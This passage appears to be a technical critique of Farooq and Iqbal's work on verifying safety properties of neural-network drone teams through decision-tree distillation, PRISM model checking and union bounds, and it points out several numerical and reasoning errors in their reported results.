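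For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of test situations, a measure Farooq and Iqbal call fidelity. Fidelity was 78.2 percent for trees given only the raw observations, so the choice of features matters a lot. Each tree has about 1,800 questions, which makes it easy for a computer to check but hard for a person to read as a whole.

#### Adding up the pairs

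Checking pairs avoids the exponential growth in joint states. To get from pairs to the whole team, Farooq and Iqbal use the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one collision is no greater than the sum over all pairs:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \;\le\; \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

Five drones form ten pairs, so if each pair collides with probability 0.03 percent, the probability of at least one collision is at most 0.3 percent. This bound holds even if some collisions make others more likely.

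However, two drones behave differently with and without their teammates, so Farooq and Iqbal add a statistical model of the other drones. The model sorts situations into 48 types by grid region, number of neighbours and distance, and estimates how a drone moves in each type from another 1,000 simulated episodes. In an assume-guarantee proof, by contrast, the neighbours' behaviour has to follow from a contract that they provably obey.

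The 48 types don't distinguish between messages. When Farooq and Iqbal included messages, the collision probability changed by less than 0.03 percentage points, which suggests that messages from other drones have little effect on collisions in this task. The task may therefore be a poor test of how well the method handles communication.

#### Results

Farooq and Iqbal report that the team of five met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. These are the safety results and the two reported failures:

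| Property | Required | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| a drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| drones always keep a minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% |
| the team gets stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| the communication network stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% |
| the team reaches all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% (failed) |
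| the drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% (failed) |

A collision probability of 0.3 percent means about one collision in every 330 episodes. For seven drones, the estimate rises to 0.41 percent.

The reported total of 16 can't be right. Farooq and Iqbal count as met another property, which requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70 percent. But they evaluate every property over 200 steps, and there are only three targets, so the team would have to capture all three within 200 steps. The calculated probability of that is 43.8 percent, so both properties fail and the team met at most 15 of the 18.

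Verification took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. Farooq and Iqbal summarise the growth as roughly 3.8 × N<sup>2.9</sup> minutes, but this formula doesn't reproduce their measurements:

| Drones | Measured time | Printed formula | Same formula with 0.7 instead of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 min | 92 min | 17 min |
| 5 | 52 min | 404 min | 74 min |
| 7 | 226 min | 1,073 min | 198 min |

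The formula's exponent is plausible, but its constant is about five times too large. Even with the constant corrected, the formula fits only loosely, because the time grew much faster between five and seven drones than between three and five. Three measurements are too few to predict the time for ten drones.

The reported size of the models is also puzzling. Farooq and Iqbal write that a model of two drones has about 160,000 reachable states. But two drones that can each start in any of 400 cells already have 160,000 combinations of starting positions, so almost none of the reported states can come from what the drones do afterwards.

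On teams that exchange continuous messages, the same procedure had lower fidelity, at 85 to 86 percent, and verification took about three hours for five drones. PRISM needs a finite number of states, so the continuous messages were first sorted into 128 groups. Trees that used the original continuous messages were no more accurate, so the grouping doesn't explain the lower fidelity.

### How far the guarantee extends to the real networks

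PRISM's calculation applies to the model of the trees. To draw conclusions about the networks, one needs to know how much the occasional disagreements matter. Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound for this:

$$p_{\text{network}} \;\le\; p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon,$$

where H is the number of steps and ε is the share of situations in which the tree and the network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, this gives

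$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 = 4.203.$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The number 4.2 is still meaningful as the expected number of times per full-length episode that a drone's tree chooses differently from its network. For a team of five, the expected total is 21 disagreements, any of which could in principle cause a crash. To prove a collision probability below 1 percent this way, even for one drone, fidelity would have to be above 99.996 percent.

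#### Evidence from simulation

Farooq and Iqbal therefore rely on simulation. They ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the 18 properties:

| Property | Tree model | Networks in simulation | Stated 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| a drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
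| at least one target reached | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| all targets reached | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

They write that the differences for the safety properties all lie within the margins, but every difference in the table is larger than its margin, so the model differs measurably from the networks. The networks did better than the model in all six cases, which is reassuring, but this may not hold for other properties or other teams.

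Simulating the networks themselves gave a collision rate of 0.2 percent in 10,000 episodes, which is already good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent for random starting positions. The trees can't turn this statistical evidence into a proof about the networks. They are more useful for finding out why a drone makes a risky move, or for recalculating the probabilities when the drones start somewhere else.

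#### Errors in the model of the neighbours

The statistical model of the other drones is another source of error. When Farooq and Iqbal halved the data used to build it, the collision probability changed by 0.08 percentage points. They treat this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, which gives 1.68 points. They then conclude that the total stays well below the 1 percent threshold.

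This is a mistake, because 1.68 points alone exceeds 1 percent. Adding it to the estimate of 0.41 percent gives 2.09 percent. The team of five would fail too, since ten pairs add 0.8 points to its 0.3 percent, for a total of 1.1 percent.

The figure of 0.08 is the change in the whole team's collision probability in one experiment, so it isn't a worst-case limit on the error for each pair either. Multiplying it by 21 may exaggerate the error, but a different set of simulated episodes could have produced a larger change.

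The union bound also becomes a problem as the team grows, because it increases with the number of pairs. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at 0.03 percent per pair the bound is 1.35 percent. Farooq and Iqbal describe this figure as approaching the threshold, but it is above the threshold. They suggest checking groups of nearby drones jointly and expect to need something like this beyond seven or eight agents.

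### The proposed remedies

Farooq and Iqbal propose two ways to get stronger guarantees, neither of which they have tried.

The first is to replace each estimated probability in the neighbour model with a range. PRISM can then calculate the worst result over all values in these ranges. Farooq and Iqbal expect the ranges to be about 0.03 to 0.05 wide. They say this would raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3 percent to about 0.8 percent and make verification two to three times slower.

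These widths look optimistic. The proposed confidence intervals are at the 99 percent level, and the typical situation in the data has only 87 observations. With that many, an action that never occurred gets a range from 0 to about 0.06, and one that occurred half the time gets a range from about 0.36 to 0.64. The bound could therefore be above 1 percent. Using ranges for the neighbours would also not account for the disagreements between trees and networks.

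The other remedy is to use assume-guarantee contracts. The example given is a rule that a drone sends an "avoid" message with probability at least 0.9 whenever another drone is within a distance of 3. A verifier could use this rule in place of estimates from simulation.

Someone would first have to find out which of the 128 codes, if any, means "avoid". The drones might also be unable to keep such a contract, because a drone observes how many neighbours it has but not how far away they are, so it may lack the information to send the warning at the right time. If designers instead trained the drones to follow a contract based on what they can observe, tools for single networks could check it on the original networks, one drone at a time.
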